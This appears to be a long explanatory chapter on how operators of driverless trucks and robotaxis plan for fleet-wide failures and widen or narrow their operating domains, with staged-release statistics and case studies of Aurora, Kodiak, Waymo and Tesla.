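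Logistics sites can fail in the same way, because one computer system often coordinates all the machines. In July 2023, ransomware disabled the system shared by the container terminals at Japan's Port of Nagoya, and container handling stopped for about two days. Physical damage can spread too. In July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire in a London warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado, which had to cancel orders.

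### What a fleet needs in reserve

David Woods, an American engineer who studies how organisations cope with surprise, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to extend its capacity to respond when events exceed what it was prepared for. The opposite is brittleness, in which a system performs well up to its limit and then suddenly collapses. Woods recommends monitoring how close a system is to running out of capacity and arranging in advance for others to provide more. For a fleet, that means deciding before an emergency when to reduce service, who will help and what will still work if the network fails.

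The trigger for shrinking should be the request rate, because the number of stuck vehicles rises too late. In the queue example, the operator could stop accepting trips in the affected area at 1.3 requests per vehicle per hour and start parking vehicles at 1.6, before the queue starts to build at 1.8. The rate should include every kind of request so that the trigger also works for unforeseen problems. The shift manager needs the authority to act alone, because about 470 vehicles would be waiting by the end of a half-hour meeting.

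Keeping enough spare staff for an event that affects the whole fleet is hard. In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED, so even with all of them on shift, there would be only one for every 43 vehicles. A company can train other employees to help and borrow remote operators from quieter cities. Borrowing works in a local storm but not when a faulty software update affects every city at once. Releasing updates to part of the fleet first reduces that risk.

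The people who answer calls from emergency services should do nothing else. During the power cut, the surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, just when dispatchers needed it. California now requires an emergency line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. To meet that limit in a disaster, a company has to staff the line for the busiest hour rather than the average one.

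Emergency crews also need ways to clear a route without a phone call. San Francisco sends companies messages asking them to avoid an area, and it sent two within five minutes of a fire near Grant Avenue during the power cut. A Waymo still blocked a responding emergency vehicle there, and a dispatcher was on hold 21 minutes after the first message. City departments asked Waymo to feed these messages directly into its software, but its representative could not commit to that at a hearing in March. A direct feed would help only if the vehicles could receive it, so crews also need a quick way to move a car by hand.

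Vehicles must be able to reach a safe place without a network, for the same reasons that apply to remote driving. The operator should also check that there are enough safe places for the whole fleet. It can simulate a lost connection for all 800 vehicles at a busy hour, mark where each one stops, and check whether any would block fire stations, hospital entrances or bridges. Koopman has proposed mock disaster drills with city officials, which would also test the telephone lines and the people.

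When many vehicles stop at once, recovery crews cannot reach them all quickly. Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles by hand during the power cut. If ten crews each needed 45 minutes per vehicle, 62 retrievals would take about five hours, and only the first few could meet a limit like Shanghai's 15 minutes. Vehicles can also run out of charge while they wait, and then need towing. On 4 July 2026, crowds and unplanned road closures trapped Waymo cars near San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of charge while idling, according to The Next Web (2026). An operator should therefore keep enough charge in each vehicle for a long wait and send crews first to the vehicles that block others.

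Freight operators also have to keep essential goods moving. Suppose a haulier's 50 driverless trucks carry 200 loads a day, and a software fault stops them all for two days. If the trucks still have cabs and the haulier can call on ten drivers who each move four loads a day, it can deliver 40 loads a day. It should agree with its customers beforehand which loads go first, such as medicines and chilled food. After two days, 320 loads are waiting. If the restarted fleet can carry only 20 more loads a day than usual, it needs 16 days to clear the backlog. If the ten drivers also keep working, using extra trucks, clearing it takes less than six days.

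A haulier that buys trucks without cabs can fall back on human drivers only if it can hire ordinary trucks at short notice, when its competitors may want them too. Warehouses and ports face a similar choice at the design stage. Warehouse staff can pick orders by hand only if they can safely enter the racks and read the labels, and port staff can release containers only if they have a recent list of where each one is. A printed or offline copy of that list costs little, but someone has to update it every day and practise using it.

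## Widening and narrowing the domain after launch

The depot truck is specified to drive only in daylight, so in December it stands idle for well over half of each day. After a few good months, the haulier will ask the maker to extend the ODD to include driving in the dark. The road between the depots also keeps changing, so last spring's test results may no longer apply. The maker needs a procedure for widening the domain and another for detecting when it has become too wide.

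### Adding a condition

For night driving, the maker could work in this order:

1. Compare the new domain with the present one. Removing the light limit changes one row of the specification, but darkness then combines with the other nine attributes, which makes nine new pairs and 36 new sets of three.
2. Look for new hazards, such as unlit broken-down cars, people in dark clothes, drunk drivers and headlights reflected in a wet road. Highway crews also close many lanes at night. The haulier has to check its own arrangements too, including who would recover a stopped truck at 3 am.
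3. Test the new combinations in simulation and on a track. Repeat the tests of the minimal risk manoeuvre, because the truck may have to find the shoulder in the dark.
4. Drive the real route with a safety driver. After each takeover, simulate what the truck would have done, since a cautious driver sometimes takes over when nothing was wrong.
5. Release the change in stages, such as one truck on dry nights, then several trucks, then rain.
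6. Before each stage, write down which results would reverse it and who has the authority to do so.

The length of a stage determines what it can detect. Suppose the truck brakes hard once every 1,000 kilometres by day, and the maker wants to know whether this happens more often at night. If events occur independently, the number in each stage follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these figures:

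| Distance at night | Hard braking expected at the daytime rate | Reverse the step at | Chance of reversing needlessly | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 2 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 10,000 km | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

At five trips a night, the shorter stage takes about three weeks and the longer one takes about 16 weeks. A three-week trial would miss a doubled rate more often than not. Some events, such as driving into a closed lane, should reverse the step after a single occurrence.

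The maker has to choose these numbers in advance because being strict will be harder later. By the tenth week the haulier will have promised night deliveries to its customers, and someone will have a plausible explanation for each hard stop. Narrowing the domain should also be easier than widening it. A shift manager should be able to withdraw night driving at once, but restoring it should require the same approval as adding it did.

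### Who approves the change

The company should not let people whose bonuses depend on the launch date approve a wider domain. The regulator and the truck's manufacturer may also have a say in the decision.

California has one of the most formal permit systems. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. An applicant for deployment must describe the ODD, list common conditions such as snow or fog in which the vehicles cannot drive reliably, and certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the ODD. The company needs the DMV's approval to widen the ODD. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In January 2024 the DMV approved Waymo's extension to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, but the commission did not approve the service until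 March, after considering objections from local governments.

Regulators can also use the same permits to narrow a domain, as the DMV did with its freeway order of November 2026. The permits are less useful against a change that does not alter the ODD, such as a software update that makes cars worse at recognising cones.

California was slower than most states to allow heavy driverless trucks, but it had done so by May 2026. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that develops a driving system for trucks, had strong commercial reasons to want the state opened. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), including California would bring the traffic the company could serve to about 60 billion vehicle miles by 2028, compared with 3.6 billion on the routes it was then opening.

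Texas did not require this kind of permit when Aurora launched there in 2025, although a law passed that year introduced a state authorisation. The main checks on Aurora's early steps were therefore its own safety case and its partners' judgement.

### Aurora's expansion from Texas

Aurora began with a narrow domain and widened it several times in 15 months:

| Date | Added to the driverless domain | Limits that remained |
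|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dallas–Houston, by day, in clear weather | One truck, with an observer in the cab from May |
| July 2025 | Night | Three trucks, with observers |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, 600 miles, westbound only | Observers, and no rain or heavy wind |
| Early 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind; the return from El Paso; El Paso–Phoenix both ways | Observers, and no severe rain |
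| March 2026 | Dallas–Laredo both ways | The same |
| July 2026 | New trucks without observers | Only a handful of the new trucks at first |

A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put people back in the cabs as observers, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora said at the time that the request concerned prototype parts in the truck and that the observer would not drive. Paccar's request in effect narrowed the operation, even though the software, route and weather had not changed.

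Aurora still calls these trips driverless, which is fair because the observer doesn't drive. But trips with an observer aboard are weaker evidence of how a truck would perform with an empty cab, because the observer can notice a burning smell or a shifting load and can talk to a police officer at the window. Removing the observer still leaves people in the operation, since Aurora also employs remote specialists who can advise a truck but don't steer it.

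Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) explains that the company started with night driving because it more than doubled the hours a truck could work. The next large constraint was weather, which restricted driverless operation in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. If trucks had to stop completely during those periods, a truck limited to 12 hours of daylight would average 7.2 hours of driving a day. Adding night driving would raise this to 14.4 hours, and driving in all weather as well would raise it to 24, before subtracting time for loading and maintenance.

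A weather limit is more restrictive on longer routes. If a 1,000-mile route had five stretches, each with acceptable weather 90% of the time, and the weather on each were independent, all five would be acceptable at once 59% of the time. Neighbouring stretches often share their weather, so the real figure would be higher, but a limit that causes minor disruption between Dallas and Houston could still make a service to Phoenix impractical.

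The route to El Paso also exposed trucks to dust storms, which can arrive too fast for a dispatcher to keep the trucks away. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes the response the company validated before opening the route. The truck slows down, and if the dust seriously degrades its perception, it pulls over or leaves the highway. To open the route, Aurora therefore had to show that a truck could stop safely when it met a storm, but not that it could drive through any storm.

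Aurora completed several steps later than planned. In July 2025 it expected to validate driving in rain and heavy wind by the end of the year, but in October it moved both to a January release. It planned to launch its observer-free fleet in the second quarter of 2026 and launched it in July. Aurora could have been waiting for the evidence, or it could have had ordinary engineering problems. Its shareholder letters give dates but no pass criteria, so an outsider can't tell which.

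Aurora validated the Laredo route faster, within six weeks of the first supervised runs. The route covers at least 400 miles and passes through San Antonio, Austin and Waco. The company attributes the speed to the "self-similarity" of American interstates, meaning that what a truck learns on one stretch largely applies to the next. This is plausible for lanes, ramps and merging traffic, but less so for the ends of a trip. On a route that Aurora planned for the sand haulier Detmar, 12 of the 60 miles are off the interstate, on smaller roads.

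In May 2026, a year after the launch, Aurora's validated domain still excluded some ordinary highway conditions, including some rain and roadworks. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promises to validate more severe rain and "the full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" in the next software release. Aurora was also testing weigh stations and refuelling at truck stops under supervision.

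Aurora needed evidence for the new trucks even on old routes, because they have a different chassis, a new computer and a laser sensor with a range of one kilometre, twice that of its predecessor. It tested the equipment on roads, on a track and in a laboratory before the launch. Earlier in the year, it had cut its driverless fleet below the ten trucks it had in December, partly to free capacity for this work and for validating new routes.

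By April 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered 370,000 driverless miles without a collision that the company itself attributed to its system. That distance is too short to establish a low rate of serious crashes. In July Aurora (2026) counted ten driverless routes. Its May list of 12 probably included both directions of a Dallas–Oklahoma City service that was still supervised.

Late that month Aurora was operating 25 trucks, only a handful of them the new model, and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) mentions a target of 1,000 trucks a year for the company that installs the equipment. At the time, Paccar still had no plans to remove drivers from its own automated trucks, and Volvo expected to begin driverless operation in early 2027.

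### Kodiak's start on private roads

Kodiak AI, another American developer, first took people out of the cab where traffic was lightest. Since around the start of 2025, its driverless trucks have hauled sand on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. The roads are rough and dusty, but few outsiders use them, and a stopped truck is not at risk from motorway traffic behind it.

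This experience should help on a highway in some ways, because Kodiak has had to maintain sensors in dust and vibration, support trucks from a distance and recover them when nobody is aboard. But that work has given the trucks little practice with merging traffic, cars that cut in, or stopping on the shoulder of a busy road. A truck also has about 12 times as much kinetic energy at 105 km/h as at 30 km/h. Kodiak therefore has to build much of the highway safety case from scratch.

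Kodiak chose Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston, the same corridor Aurora had started with. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that by late September the trucks were completing the run without the safety observer taking control, and Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. Earlier that month, Kodiak AI (2026) put the readiness of its safety case at 93%.

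Such a percentage helps manage a project but does not measure risk. If the missing 7% includes the evidence that a truck can stop safely after losing power, the truck is not ready. Runs without a takeover are better evidence, but 100 in a row would still be compatible with a true takeover rate of 3 in 100. On 1 December, Kodiak was still approaching its driverless highway debut (Fisher, 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*).

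Aurora and Kodiak widened their domains in opposite orders. Aurora started on valuable highway routes but had observers in its cabs for more than a year, while Kodiak first ran trucks with no one in the cab and moved to highways later. Kodiak's order exposes fewer people to early mistakes but takes longer to produce evidence from highways. By mid-2026, neither company had a large highway fleet operating without observers.

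### Waymo's method for winter

Snow is harder to add to the domain than darkness because it changes the road surface, hides the markings and blocks sensors at once. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out a four-step method for adding it.

Waymo began by dividing winter into conditions, from a light dusting to a white-out, and from ploughed roads to slush and patches of ice. It drove tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It then fitted the vehicle with heating elements and an automatic cleaning system to keep the sensors clear. It also adapted the software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and to drive more slowly and accelerate and brake more gently when grip is low.

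Third, Waymo validates the system on real roads, on closed courses where engineers make cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation. With simulation, engineers can keep testing in summer and cover events too rare to wait for, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. Finally, Waymo opens the service with guidelines on the local conditions in which cars may operate.

Dividing winter into separate conditions is the most useful part, because their demands differ so much. A car that can stop from 50 km/h in 26 metres on a good surface needs about 103 metres on ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. To stop within 26 metres on ice, it would have to slow to 24 km/h before reaching it. Each car also measures the weather and shares the data with the others in the city.

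The method is sensible, but Waymo's description of it includes no thresholds for passing and no criteria for reversing a release. Tens of thousands of miles is also a small sample once engineers divide it among half a dozen kinds of snow. If Waymo changes its software in April, it may have to wait until December to check the simulation against new snow on the same streets. A cautious operator could start with cold, dry days, then add ploughed roads, then light snowfall, and treat ice as a reason to stop until it had a full winter of supervised results.

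### When the place changes and the software does not

The evidence behind an ODD can go out of date even if the ODD's wording stays the same. Suppose the highway authority replaces a junction near the second depot with a roundabout. As soon as the maker updates the map, the roundabout is inside the depot truck's ODD, although nobody has tested the truck there.

Seasons have a similar effect. A truck that started work in May may not encounter low rush-hour sun and wet leaves on the lane markings until November. Traffic changes too. Electric scooters can become common on a route within a year, and a second haulier's driverless trucks might brake for the same shadows as the first haulier's.

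People also adapt to the machines. If a truck always leaves a generous gap, commuters learn that they can cut into it. Pedestrians may learn that a robotaxi always stops and begin to step out in front of it, and eventually one may do so too late for it to stop.

| What changes | Field measure that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Road layout | Places where the cameras disagree with the map |
| Season | Detection distances, compared with the same month a year earlier |
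| Traffic habits | Cut-ins and hard braking per 100 km, by road and hour |
| Vehicle types | Share of nearby objects that the software cannot classify |
| Something nobody expected | The Good–Turing estimate of new event types, recalculated each month |

Crashes are too rare to show quickly that a route has become more dangerous. Suppose drivers cut in front of the depot truck twice every 100 kilometres, and 1 cut-in in 100,000 causes a crash. The truck drives 131,000 kilometres a year, so it would have one crash in about 38 years. If commuters learn the habit and cut-ins triple, the risk triples to one crash in about 13 years, and the haulier could wait a decade for a crash to reveal the change. But cut-ins would rise from about 7 a day to 22, which anyone looking at the log would notice within the week.

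Software updates can hide gradual changes in road and traffic conditions. If an update halves the rate of hard braking while changes in traffic double it, the measured rate stays the same. Engineers can separate the effects of the update from those of the traffic by running an old version of the software on new recordings. If last year's version correctly detects fewer hazards in this November's recordings than in last November's, the road has probably changed. This test works well for perception but less well for driving decisions, because the other vehicles in a recording can't react when the software makes a different choice.

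The response can be small. If cut-ins have risen only between seven and nine in the morning, the haulier can withdraw those trips while the maker tests a larger gap or a lower speed. The haulier can also send the truck by another surveyed route until it has results for the roundabout. It should make these changes without waiting to find the cause, because losing a few trips is better than driving for a month on evidence that no longer applies.

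### Bounded and general driving systems

Developers disagree about whether a vehicle should enter new conditions one at a time. Waymo and Aurora add a city, a route or a kind of weather once they have validated it. Tesla and Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, each train a general driving system meant to work in places that weren't in its training data. Tesla trains its system on video from customers' cars, and Wayve's does not depend on a detailed map of each city.

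The difference in training is smaller than it sounds. Waymo also describes a single system that works across diverse conditions, and Aurora calls its system "sufficiently generalized" to expand across the southern United States. The dispute is mainly about how much local evidence a company needs before letting a vehicle drive somewhere without a person ready to correct it.

Boundaries are needed because good average results can hide poor performance in a particular condition. If a company adds one condition at a time and results get worse, its engineers know to suspect the new condition and can remove it. The company still needs to work this way after millions of miles with a supervising driver, because the driver's corrections hide what would have happened without them.

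Supporters of a general driver can reply that a boundary protects people less than it seems to. Roads inside it change and rare events happen there too, so every vehicle will eventually meet a situation that nobody has validated it for. People's safety then depends on the system's general competence, which a learned system acquires from varied experience. An event that one city's fleet meets once in ten years will occur about five times a year in a fleet spread over 50 such cities. Local validation also costs money, so small towns may wait decades for a service. If the system is safer than human drivers, people will die during that wait in crashes it would have prevented.

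Both arguments are valid but limited. Which one policy should be based on depends on how well driving skill transfers, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Aurora took six weeks to add the Laredo route, which suggests that skill transfers well between similar highways, though the company mapped the route and ran it with supervision before it removed the driver. Wayve reported in 2025 that its British-trained system drove roughly as well in the United States as in Britain after training on about 500 hours of American driving data, gathered over eight weeks. That is quick, given that Americans drive on the other side of the road, but the system still needed local data, and both results were for supervised driving.

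Tesla sells its supervised system in several countries, which shows that the software can drive there under supervision but not that it could drive alone. When the company began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it limited the service to part of the city and put an employee in each car. Poor visibility has also been a problem. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

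A driving system's faults can transfer to new areas along with its skills. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and then in the San Francisco Bay Area because they ran the same faulty software. Validating the Bay Area separately did not keep the fault out, and experience in many cities did not fix it, which counts against a simple version of each position. Boundaries did limit exposure to the fault. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto, and could suspend all freeway driving while continuing service on ordinary streets.

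A better test would start with a frozen version of the software. Someone outside the company would choose 20 unfamiliar cities and several kinds of weather, and the cars would drive there under supervision before the developer collected any local data. For each place, the testers would calculate:

transfer ratio = serious errors per km in the new place / serious errors per km at home

If the system makes one serious error per 10,000 kilometres in its home city, driving 30,000 kilometres in a new city without one would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher there. The testers should also record how often the system detected that it was in difficulty, because a car that stops and requests help does less harm than one that keeps driving.

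The spread of the ratios matters more than their average. If all 20 were close to 1, checking the twenty-first city in detail would add little, and the general approach's record would justify a faster release. If 19 were close to 1 and the other were 9, the average would be only 1.4, but one city would have nine times the usual rate of errors. Local validation would then be worthwhile unless the developer could have predicted which city it would be. The same developer's ratios might also be consistent across cities but vary widely with weather, in which case it could expand freely across a dry region but should add snow step by step.

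Even a system that passed would need limits, some of them physical. A truck that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 121 metres to stop from 105 km/h, so in fog with 60 metres of visibility it must slow to 72 km/h, however well it has learned to drive. Other limits are needed where test results are missing. A developer with no results for freezing rain does not know whether its general driver can handle those conditions, so freezing rain should stay outside the driverless domain until tests with someone at the wheel have shown that it can.
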